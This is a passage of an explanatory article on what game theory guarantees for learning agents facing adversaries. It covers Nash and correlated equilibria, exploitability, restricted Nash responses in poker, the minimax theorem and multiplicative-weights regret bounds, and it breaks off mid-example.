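# What game theory can and cannot guarantee for learning agents that face adversaries

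## What does it mean for a learning agent to be robust?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or agent, observes its surroundings, acts, collects a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more later. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car at an intersection. The car has to anticipate what other drivers will do, and its own move changes the situation everybody faces a second later.

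An agent is robust if it keeps doing acceptably well when the other parties it deals with behave badly, whether because they are hostile or because they break down. This definition is too loose to prove anything about. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on several parties' choices, offers more exact definitions based on equilibria, regret bounds and worst-case values. An agent that perfectly satisfies one of these definitions can still fall far short of another.

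### Games, strategies and best responses

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In rock-paper-scissors two players choose at the same moment. With a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the first player's payoffs are these:

| First player | Opponent shows rock | Opponent shows paper | Opponent shows scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
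| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The opponent's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed, so one player's gain is the other's loss and the game is called zero-sum. A game without this property is general-sum. Most dealings between people, firms or software agents are general-sum, since both sides can gain or both can lose.

A strategy (reinforcement learning researchers say "policy") is a rule that fixes what a player does in each situation, possibly with probabilities. Always showing rock is a pure strategy. Showing rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each is a mixed one. Write $\pi_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $\pi_{-i}$ for everybody else's, and $u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for what player $i$ earns on average when all of them draw their actions independently. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against given strategies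 of the others:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Against the player who favours rock, an opponent who always shows paper wins 40% of the games, ties 30% and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a game. Paper is the best response, because always showing rock would break even and always showing scissors would lose 0.1 points a game. The opponent's advantage would be too small to notice over ten games, but over a thousand it comes to about 100 points, roughly four standard deviations above breaking even. Against a player who always shows rock, the same opponent wins 1 point every game.

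The bias is realistic, since people tend to open with rock, according to experiments cited in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026). Language models have trouble mixing too. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster made the first player's prize for matching on one action eight times the base prize. In equilibrium the first player should still pick each action half the time, because an opponent who can guess the choice will choose the other one. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, all six models picked the action with the larger prize in 95% or more of their replies, about as often as human subjects had in an earlier experiment.

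With a smaller, symmetric prize, the models' choices did average one half, but the models were not randomizing. One of them, Gemma 4, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and Foster had varied the order of the actions. An opponent who could see the prompt would have beaten it every time.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

If every player's strategy is a best response to the others', nobody has a reason to move alone. That is a Nash equilibrium: independent strategies $\pi^*$ such that, for every player $i$ and every alternative $\pi_i$,

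$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$$

Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players play each action a third of the time. They must choose independently, meaning that each player draws its own random number without seeing the other's.

Without that requirement the set of equilibria grows. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action $a$ from a distribution $\sigma$ that everybody knows, and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, having heard its part, gains by doing something else. Formally, for every player $i$ and every function $\phi$ that replaces recommended actions by others,

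$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})]$$

A traffic light is a mediator. Suppose two drivers meet at an intersection. If both yield, they get 6 each. If one goes and the other yields, they get 7 and 2 respectively. If both go, they get 0. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works out this game, usually known as chicken, in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* In its mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver yields two-thirds of the time and earns 4.67 on average. Now add a traffic light that shows both drivers red half the time and gives each driver the only green a quarter of the time. The average rises to 5.25. A driver with a green light knows that the other will yield, and a driver with a red light would earn no more by going.

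A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker. It only rules out gains from committing to one fixed action $a_i'$ before hearing the recommendation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } a_i'$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the converses fail. Garrido-Merchán uses rock-paper-scissors to show how badly the second converse fails. Suppose the mediator always tells both players to show the same move, chosen uniformly at random, so that every game is a tie. A player who committed in advance to any one move would also average zero, so the coarse condition holds. Yet a player who is told "rock" knows that the opponent will also show rock, and could win with paper. Play can therefore meet the coarse condition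 even when each player can predict the other's next move with certainty.

### What one player can secure, and what it leaves on the table

Equilibria describe a whole group of players, whereas an agent that faces an adversary controls only its own strategy. The security value, or maximin value, is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. With $x$ for player $i$'s own strategy and $y$ for everybody else's, the formula is

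$$\text{sec}_i = \max_{x} \min_{y} u_i(x, y)$$

The security value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, since uniform random play averages zero against any opponent. The strategy that favours rock guarantees only −0.1. At the intersection, the security value is 2, which a driver can guarantee by always yielding, but this is well below what either driver could hope for.

In a two-player zero-sum game the first player's security value is also the value of the game, $v$ (the minimax theorem supplies the reason). Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent wins against a strategy beyond that value:

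$$\text{expl}(\pi_1) = v - \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

The player who favours rock has an exploitability of 0.1, the player who always shows it has 1, and the uniform player has 0.

An agent with zero exploitability does not necessarily play well. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors...*, argue for judging agents on both exploitability and how well they play. They had 43 programs from two competitions in the early 2000s play matches of 1,000 rounds. Choosing moves uniformly at random averages zero points against these programs. Greenberg, a program that searches for patterns in its opponent's past moves, won 288 points a match on average and lost no more than about 4 points a match to any program in the pool. Always playing rock lost 610 points on average and all 1,000 against its worst opponent. Greenberg's 4-point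 loss is only a lower bound on its exploitability, since an opponent built to beat it could win more. When Lanctot and colleagues trained opponents against each program separately, they found that the program's worst opponent in the pool won, on average, about three quarters as many points as the trained opponents did.

Sometimes a player's strategy is in the open before anyone else chooses, as with a published pricing rule or a program whose code others can read. The Stackelberg value is what a player earns by committing openly to its best strategy while the other player best-responds, with ties going the committed player's way:

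$$\max_{\pi_1} \; \max_{\pi_2 \in BR_2(\pi_1)} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

In rock-paper-scissors this is 0 again, and commitment doesn't help. In general-sum games commitment can help a lot. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the leader's first action earns it 2 if the follower picks its own first action and 4 if the follower picks its second. The leader's second action earns it 1 or 3 in the same two cases. The follower earns 1 for matching the leader's choice and 0 otherwise. When both move at once, the leader takes its first action, which is better whatever the follower does. The follower matches it, and the leader earns 2. If the leader instead commits to choosing by coin toss, both of the follower's actions give the follower the same expected payoff. It can therefore pick its second, in which case the leader averages 3.5.

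All these quantities concern fixed strategies, and a learning agent changes its strategy as it goes. Regret is a score for a whole history of play. It is how much more the best single action would have earned over $T$ rounds, against the same moves by the others:

$$R_T = \max_{a'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(a', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t) \right]$$

If an opponent plays rock 40 times in 100 rounds and paper and scissors 30 times each, always playing paper would earn 10. A learner that broke even against this opponent has a regret of 10, or 0.1 per round. A no-regret learner's regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other players do. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof that no deterministic learner can achieve this, because an adversary who can compute the learner's next move can make that move fail every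 round.

Swap regret is stricter. It is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, for each action separately:

$$R_T^{\text{swap}} = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(\phi(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t) \right]$$

The two players who always tie because they show the same thing have no regret if each action comes up equally often. But either player would have won every round by showing paper wherever it showed rock, scissors wherever it showed paper, and rock wherever it showed scissors, so each has a swap regret of 1 a round. Hartline shows that players have no regret exactly when the record of their joint play forms a coarse correlated equilibrium, and no swap regret exactly when it forms a correlated equilibrium.

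### Games with a changing state

In plain rock-paper-scissors nothing carries over from one round to the next. Deal each player four rock cards, four paper and four scissors, each good for one use, and something does: the cards left in both hands. A Markov game adds such a state $s$ to the players and actions, together with a rule for how the joint action changes it and a reward $R_i(s, a)$ for each player at each step. Player $i$'s payoff from state $s$ is the expected sum of rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

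$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s \right]$$

With a single player, this is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The definitions above still apply with $V$ in place of $u$, though finding the strategies they describe may be much harder.

A good score against a training partner can be misleading in such games. Garrido-Merchán analyses a zero-sum game that alternates between matching pennies and a second small game more favourable to the first player, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting from matching pennies, the game is worth 4.74 to the first player. Against one fixed partner, a first player that picks its first action 80% of the time in both games earns 6.71, but only because the partner plays badly. A best-responding opponent would hold the same strategy to −1.26, which is 6 below the game's value, so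 the strategy's exploitability is 6.

### Five threats

"Adversary" can mean several things. Researchers in computer security, and increasingly in machine learning, begin by writing down a threat model. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a threat model as the assumptions about the attacker, especially what information the attacker has. Five threats to learning agents are worth distinguishing.

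The simplest adversary is an opponent inside the game who follows the rules and plays to make the agent lose. In the worst case, this opponent knows the agent's strategy completely, though not its next random draw, and plays the best response to it. Exploitability measures how much damage this worst-case opponent does. An opponent that beats the agent may still be weak against others. Always playing paper beats an agent that always plays rock but loses every round to scissors, and the programs that defeat superhuman Go engines are weak Go players.

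A patient opponent knows that the agent is learning and plans beyond the current round, choosing its moves to influence what the agent learns. A seller might accept low prices from an automated bidder for a month to teach it a habit that the seller can exploit the next month. Hartline calls a learner manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can beat its own Stackelberg value against that learner by a margin that does not fade with time. Regret detects this poorly because it is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, as if they would have been the same however the learner had played.

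Nash equilibrium does not account for coalitions, because its definition covers only players who deviate alone. Suppose three players each name one of the other two. If two of them name each other, each gains half a point and the third loses a point. Otherwise, everyone scores zero. If all three choose at random, they are in a Nash equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two of them agree beforehand to name each other, the third loses a point every round, no matter whom they name.

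In cooperative settings the danger may come from a faulty teammate. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents share a payoff of 10 if both choose their first action, but −20 if one of them chooses its second action instead. A third action always yields between 0 and 4. Agents trained together under central control will settle on the first action. If one of them later malfunctions and switches to its second, the team goes from gaining 10 a round to losing 20, even though the game has no opponent. Engineers call components "Byzantine" if they may fail in arbitrary ways, including the way a saboteur would choose.

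Finally, the agent's model of the game may be wrong. For example, it may not know that in its version of rock-paper-scissors, beating scissors with rock pays 2 points instead of 1. If it plays each action a third of the time, which would be optimal in the ordinary game, an opponent who always plays rock wins a third of a point per round from it on average. The error may be accidental, or someone may have introduced it deliberately. The 2025 work on black-box attacks studies an attacker who can only disturb what the agents observe and cannot read their observations.

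### What to ask of a guarantee

To evaluate a claim that an agent is robust, safe or unexploitable, we therefore need to know which opponents it covers, what it assumes, and whether training reaches the strategy it describes. For example, the claim that uniform play in rock-paper-scissors cannot lose on average holds against any opponent in the game. It assumes that the payoffs match the table and that the player can make random choices nobody can predict. Language models may not meet the second assumption. Foster found that none of the six models could reliably choose with stated probabilities without an outside source of random numbers, and most remained exploitable even with one.

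Learning agents can fail to find this game's equilibrium even though it takes one line to write down. Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against others of the same type using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each action's long-run payoff and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Agents that could see only the previous round lost 995 points per 1,000-round match to the program that exploited them most, even when each training run was measured at its best. Agents that could see the last ten rounds lost about 9, no more than uniform play lost in the same, somewhat noisy, measurement.

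## What does playing an equilibrium guarantee?

An agent that does not know who its opponents will be can compute a Nash equilibrium and play its own strategy from it. In a two-player zero-sum game, this guarantees the agent at least the value of the game on average, whoever the opponent is. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may guarantee very little, because its payoff depends on whether the other players also follow theirs.

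### The minimax theorem

The zero-sum guarantee rests on a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) quotes von Neumann's later remark that "there could be no theory of games" without it. With $x$ for the first player's mixed strategy and $y$ for the opponent's, the minimax theorem is

$$\max_x \min_y u_1(x, y) = v = \min_y \max_x u_1(x, y)$$

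On the left, the first player announces its probabilities and the opponent picks the reply that hurts the first player most. On the right, the opponent announces first. Announcing first can't help, so the left side is never larger than the right. By the theorem, announcing first doesn't hurt either, provided that both players may mix. In rock-paper-scissors, both sides are 0 with mixing, but without it the left side is -1 and the right side is 1, because a player who has to name a single move in advance loses.

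Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, recommends a half-page proof by Lynn Loomis. Picture the game as a table in which the first player chooses a row and the opponent a column. Let $u$ be the highest payoff the first player can guarantee itself, and $w$ the lowest payoff to which the opponent can limit the first player. The proof shows that $u = w$. This is obvious for a table with one cell. For a larger table, suppose it is true for all smaller ones.

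Take a mix that guarantees the first player $u$ and an opponent's mix that holds the first player to $w$. If every row earns exactly $w$ against the opponent's mix, and every column yields exactly $u$ against the first player's, then the payoff when the two mixes are played against each other equals both $u$ and $w$, so $u = w$ and the proof is done. Otherwise, some row earns less than $w$ (or some column yields more than $u$, and the same argument works with the players swapped). Removing that row leaves a smaller table with a value $w'$. Then $w' \le u \le w$, where the first inequality holds because the first player has lost an option.

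Suppose that $w'$ were below $w$. The opponent could then shift a little probability towards its best mix for the smaller table. All the remaining rows would earn less than $w$, and so would the crossed-out row if the shift were small enough, because it was already below $w$. The opponent would then hold the first player below $w$ in the full table, which contradicts the definition of $w$. So $w' = w$, and $u$ equals both because it lies between them.

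### Why the opponent's motives don't matter

Suppose $x^*$ and $y^*$ form a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. By definition, the opponent cannot gain by moving from $y^*$ to any other strategy $y$:

$$u_2(x^*, y) \le u_2(x^*, y^*)$$

The opponent's payoff is the first player's with the sign reversed, so

$$u_1(x^*, y) \ge u_1(x^*, y^*)$$

The first player therefore loses nothing if the opponent switches from $y^*$ to another strategy $y$. Since $y$ can be any strategy, $x^*$ guarantees the first player at least $u_1(x^*, y^*)$. No strategy guarantees more, because none does better than $x^*$ against $y^*$. So the equilibrium payoff is the value $v$, and $x^*$ is a security strategy. This guarantee holds even if the opponent is irrational or isn't trying to win.

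For example, suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, the first player shows heads 40% of the time. It then averages 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 against heads and 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 against tails. Every opponent therefore loses 0.2 a round on average, whether they are an expert, a beginner or someone who always shows tails.

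Learning agents rarely reach an exact equilibrium, but the guarantee weakens gradually. If a strategy $\pi_1$ has exploitability $e$, its worst result is $v - e$ by the definition of exploitability, so for every opponent

$$u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) \ge v - e$$

This guarantee holds only on average, so a player can still lose on a given night. The guaranteed value may also be negative. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand even with perfect play (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026, *AlphaExploitem*). This is why *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) requires players to take each role half of the time when it claims that nobody can do better than tie against a strategy with zero exploitability.

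### What goes wrong in general-sum games

Here is a game in which one player's loss is not the other's gain. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays T | 3, 3 | −10, 2 |
| Row plays B | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with L whatever Row does, and Row's best response to L is T. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore T and L, which gives each player 3. If Column plays R instead, it loses 1 point and Row loses 13. Row could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by playing B. The first inequality of the proof still holds, because Column cannot gain by switching from L, but it no longer implies anything about Row's payoff.

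Column may play R without being malicious. Ganzfried (2022) points out in *Safe Equilibrium* that an opponent who looks irrational may only assess the payoffs differently, or may have computed a different equilibrium. If Column plays R with probability $q$, T earns Row $3 - 13q$ on average and B earns 1, so T is better on average when $q$ is below 2/13, or about 15%. B earns Row 2 points less per round than T against a Column who simply wants points, but it is clearly the right choice against one who wants Row to lose.

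In one of Ganzfried's examples, a defender guards one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The payoffs imply that the defender averages −0.96 in equilibrium, and that its security strategy guarantees the same −0.96 against any attacker. The equilibrium strategy guarantees only −3.06, which is what the defender gets if the attacker always attacks the first target. The attacker can do this without lowering its own payoff, because all three targets are equally good for it when the defender plays the equilibrium strategy. So the equilibrium strategy exposes the defender to a large risk without raising its average payoff in equilibrium. This happens because the defender's equilibrium probabilities are the ones that keep the attacker indifferent, and in a general-sum game those may protect the defender badly.

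### Which equilibrium?

In the many games with several equilibria, a player also has to guess which one the others will follow. At the intersection described earlier, one equilibrium is for the first driver to go and the second to yield, and another is the reverse. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which it goes, each is playing an equilibrium strategy, but both get 0, less than the 2 that yielding guarantees.

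This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose the first player takes its strategy from one equilibrium and the opponent from another. The first player's strategy guarantees it at least $v$, and the opponent's holds it to at most $v$, so the result is exactly $v$. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable. Some general-sum games also have this property. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves it for a class of games between a defender and an attacker, so a defender in those games doesn't risk picking the wrong equilibrium. With a third player, the guarantee can fail even when all payoffs sum to zero, as in the example of the three players who name one another.

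### Between equilibrium and security

Security strategies can be far too cautious in general-sum games. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In the equilibrium that the car prefers, it maintains its speed and the family waits. If the family crosses anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. If both sides play their security strategies, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. A sensible driver would slow down while the family waits, but this is neither an equilibrium nor a pair of security strategies.

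Lanzetti and colleagues propose a compromise. Each player prepares for the worst behaviour within a distance $\varepsilon$ of what it expects the others to do, and the expectations have to be correct:

$$\pi_i^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_i} \; \min_{\sigma \in B_\varepsilon(\pi_{-i}^*)} u_i(\pi_i, \sigma)$$

Here $B_\varepsilon(\pi_{-i}^*)$ contains every way the others could behave that differs from $\pi_{-i}^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the players are at a Nash equilibrium, and when $\varepsilon$ is very large, they use security strategies. For a suitable value in between, the car slows down and the family waits. In a two-player zero-sum game $\varepsilon$ makes no difference, because Nash equilibrium strategies and security strategies are the same.

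Ganzfried's "safe equilibrium" is similar. The player assumes that its opponent plays a best response with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and whatever hurts the player most with probability $\varepsilon$. In the game with T and B, Row plays T under both proposals when $\varepsilon$ is below 2/13 and B when it is above. The game doesn't determine $\varepsilon$, so somebody has to choose it. These methods suit accidental deviations, such as those of careless pedestrians or faulty sensors. They are not much use against a determined adversary, who can deviate from the expected behaviour more often than $\varepsilon$ allows.

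### The price of the guarantee

The objection to equilibrium play in zero-sum games is that it misses chances to exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors it wins nothing on average, even against the weakest opponent. In poker it profits from outright blunders, but not by much. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured this in two-player limit Texas hold'em, counting winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750. Against A60, a notably weak program, the paper's near-equilibrium program, CFR5, won 93, while a strategy computed specifically to beat A60 won 2,170.

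That strategy lost to all seven other programs in the test, by as much as 701, and it lost 620 to CFR5. Most of the best responses that Johanson and colleagues computed for other programs did similarly badly against opponents they weren't designed for, and every one of them lost even to A60. A best response is optimized entirely for a model of the opponent, so it can lose badly when the model is wrong.

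An agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), Ganzfried and the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm first conjectured that this was impossible, then found algorithms that do it. The agent waits for gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's payoff even against an equilibrium strategy, and can then risk what it has gained from them. Rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts because every move does equally well against uniform play, so any attempt to win more than zero risks a loss.

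### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues proposed a way to choose how much to risk. Suppose the agent has a model of its opponent and trusts that model to a degree $p$ between 0 and 1. The agent then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and may otherwise play as it likes. The agent's equilibrium strategy in the modified game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when $p = 0$ and a best response to the model when $p = 1$.

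If the model is that the opponent always shows rock, the solution can be worked out by hand:

| Trust in the model | Restricted Nash response | Average if the model is right | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The restricted response in the middle row wins twice as much from the rock player as a simpler strategy with the same risk. An agent could also limit its risk to 1/3 by playing paper a third of the time and randomizing uniformly otherwise, but it would then win only 1/3 from the rock player. The restricted response does better because it never plays scissors, which lose to the expected rock, and it plays some rock to limit its loss if the opponent switches to scissors.

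No strategy makes better use of the same risk. Let $\sigma$ be the model, and let $\pi$ be a restricted Nash response with exploitability $e$. The free part of the opponent does as much damage as possible, so in the modified game the agent earns

$$p \, u_1(\pi, \sigma) + (1 - p)(v - e)$$

In the modified game, any other strategy $\pi'$ with exploitability of at most $e$ would earn at least $p \, u_1(\pi', \sigma) + (1 - p)(v - e)$. But $\pi$ is a best response in that game, so $\pi'$ can't earn more than $\pi$ does. Therefore $u_1(\pi, \sigma) \ge u_1(\pi', \sigma)$ whenever $p$ is above zero, which means that no strategy can win more than $\pi$ from the modelled opponent without being more exploitable.

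In the poker experiment, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ for each opponent so that the response's exploitability came to about 100. Against A60 they got these results:

| Strategy | Winnings against A60 | Worst result against the seven others | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR5 (near-equilibrium) | 93 | 0 | 56 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |

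So the restricted response won six times as much from A60 as equilibrium play did, and lost little elsewhere. But the limit of 100 isn't a strict guarantee. Texas hold'em was too large to solve, so Johanson and colleagues computed exploitability in a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical. A strategy's exploitability in the real game may differ.

### How much trust has the opponent earned?

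Johanson and colleagues set $p$ by hand, whereas the agent in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) sets it from what it observes. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in each of several types of situation. For each frequency, it keeps a confidence interval that stays valid however often the agent checks it. The agent treats a difference from the equilibrium frequency as real only when the whole interval lies well away from that frequency, and even then it assumes the smallest difference the interval allows.

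The agent next computes restricted responses for several values of $p$. Before playing one, it calculates the response's exact exploitability and rejects the response if that exceeds a budget. Because this check doesn't use the opponent model, a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot make the agent lose more than the budget on average, even to an opponent who knows its strategy and adapts every hand.

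Li and Huang tested the agent in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, against 24 artificial opponents for 800 hands each. By the end of the matches, the agent was winning 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play would guarantee, and its exploitability never exceeded the budget of 0.15 chips per hand. A rival method that switches to a full best response only after a weakness is proven profitable gained 0.034. Another, which used a coin toss each hand to choose between equilibrium play and a best response to the same model, gained 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, almost 14 times the budget.

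Adjusting $p$ automatically helped less than one might expect. With $p$ fixed at 0.5, restricted responses gained 0.193 and happened to stay within the budget. The check is more clearly valuable against a deceptive opponent. One test opponent played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

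The agent's main weakness is that it learns slowly. With full knowledge of the 24 opponents, it would have gained 1.169 chips per hand, more than five times what it did gain. Half of the opponents made small errors everywhere rather than a few large ones, and small errors are hard to tell from chance. In a separate test against those 12, the agent began to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of the game, it gained nothing in 800 hands from three opponents who each made isolated blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, because the situations in which they blundered came up too rarely.

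Observing more hands doesn't always help, because poker players who fold don't show their cards. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proves that the obvious estimate, based on revealed hands, can converge to the wrong answer. If an opponent shows its cards when it calls and hides them when it folds, the revealed hands include no folds, however often it folds. Guo's remedy is to steer play towards situations where the opponent's cards will be revealed unless it folds, and then infer the folded hands by subtraction. For example, if an opponent holds a strong hand in 50% of deals, and calls and reveals one in 30% of deals, it must be folding a strong hand in the other 20%. The agent only steers play in ways that keep its worst-case result above a chosen floor. In a simulation with a million hands, this method raised the gain that Guo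 could certify against one opponent who folds too often from 0.485 to 0.692. The subtraction assumes that the opponent's strategy stays fixed while the agent gathers data, but the floor holds even if the strategy changes.

Other researchers train neural networks to exploit opponents directly, without computing a worst case. Murgoci and colleagues' network won about 1 big blind (a standard unit of betting) per hand from weak players in Leduc hold'em, twice what a similar network trained only by self-play won. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) reports an average gain of 0.106 big blinds over equilibrium play against 12 opponents. Most of that gain came from one opponent who raised recklessly, and without that opponent the average would have been 0.041. Against an opponent who called slightly too often, the network did 0.171 big blinds worse than equilibrium play.

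Both teams tested whether their networks were safe by playing them against an equilibrium strategy, and both networks came close to breaking even. This is weak evidence of safety, because a rock-paper-scissors player who always shows rock also breaks even against an equilibrium strategy.

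## Do learning agents converge in two-player zero-sum games?

Linear programming solves a two-player zero-sum game of moderate size if someone can list all the payoffs. Learning agents usually have to find good strategies through play, often self-play, where an agent trains against a copy of itself or an earlier version. If self-play brings the agent close to an equilibrium strategy, the guarantee from the minimax theorem applies, even against opponents it never faced in training. Simple learning rules do approach equilibrium in these games, but often only when their strategies are averaged over time. Their current strategies can keep circling the equilibrium or drift away from it.

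### Multiplicative weights

The most obvious learning rule, playing whichever action would have earned the most so far, is deterministic, so an adversary can make its choice fail every round. Hartline shows that with two actions, the rule's regret can stay at about 0.5 per round however long the game lasts.

Multiplicative weights, also known as exponential weights or Hedge, shifts its probabilities gradually. Every action starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the learner picks an action with probability proportional to its weight and then sees what every action would have earned. It multiplies each action's weight by $(1+\varepsilon)^u$, where $u$ is the payoff, between 0 and 1, that the action would have earned and $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate.

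In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win could score 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.21. If the opponent plays rock in the first round, paper's weight becomes 1.21, rock's becomes 1.1 and scissors' stays at 1. The learner then plays paper 37% of the time, rock 33% and scissors 30%. After ten rounds of rock, it plays paper 65% of the time.

The regret bound has a short proof. With $k$ actions, the total weight starts at $k$. In a round where the learner expects to earn $g$, the total grows by a factor of at most $1 + \varepsilon g$, because $(1+\varepsilon)^u \le 1 + \varepsilon u$ when $u$ is between 0 and 1. If the learner expects to earn $G$ over all $T$ rounds, the final total is therefore at most $k e^{\varepsilon G}$. It is also at least the weight of the best single action, which is $(1+\varepsilon)^B$ if that action would have earned $B$. Taking logarithms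 gives

$$B \ln(1+\varepsilon) \le \ln k + \varepsilon G$$

For learning rates up to 1, $\ln(1+\varepsilon)$ is at least $\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and using $B \le T$, we get

$$B - G \le \varepsilon T + \frac{\ln k}{\varepsilon}$$

The two terms on the right are equal when $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln k / T}$, and the average regret per round is then at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}$$

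With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.0105 and the average regret is at most about 0.021. With 1,000 actions, the average regret is still at most 0.053. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The bound holds whatever the opponent does, but in exchange the learner reacts slowly. At a learning rate of 0.0105, it would play paper only about half the time after the opponent had played rock for 100 rounds.

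### From low regret to equilibrium

Now let both players learn. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of their mixed strategies over $T$ rounds, $\bar u$ the first player's average payoff, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the two players' average regrets. Any fixed strategy $x$ would have earned the first player $u_1(x, \bar y)$ on average, because expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities. The same goes for the second player, so the definition of regret gives

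$$\max_x u_1(x, \bar y) = \bar u + r_1, \qquad \min_y u_1(\bar x, y) = \bar u - r_2$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first, we get

$$\max_x u_1(x, \bar y) - \min_y u_1(\bar x, y) = r_1 + r_2$$

The left side is the exploitability of $\bar x$ plus the exploitability of $\bar y$. If both regrets go to zero, so do both exploitabilities. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, credits this result to a 1999 paper by Freund and Schapire. After 10,000 rounds, the average strategies of two multiplicative-weights learners with three actions each have exploitabilities that sum to at most 0.042. If payoffs range from −1 to 1, as in the original rock-paper-scissors table, this bound doubles to 0.084.

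The result guarantees nothing about any particular round. If two players show the same move as each other in every round, and each move comes up equally often, their average strategies are exactly the equilibrium ones, but anyone who knew the pattern could beat either of them every time.

### Strategies that never settle

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, analyse a very simple example. They were interested in image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network, a kind of training that often oscillates. In the example, one player chooses a number $x$ and wants the product $xy$ to be small, while the other chooses $y$ and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Suppose that each player repeatedly takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that improves its own result fastest,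 and that both move at once:

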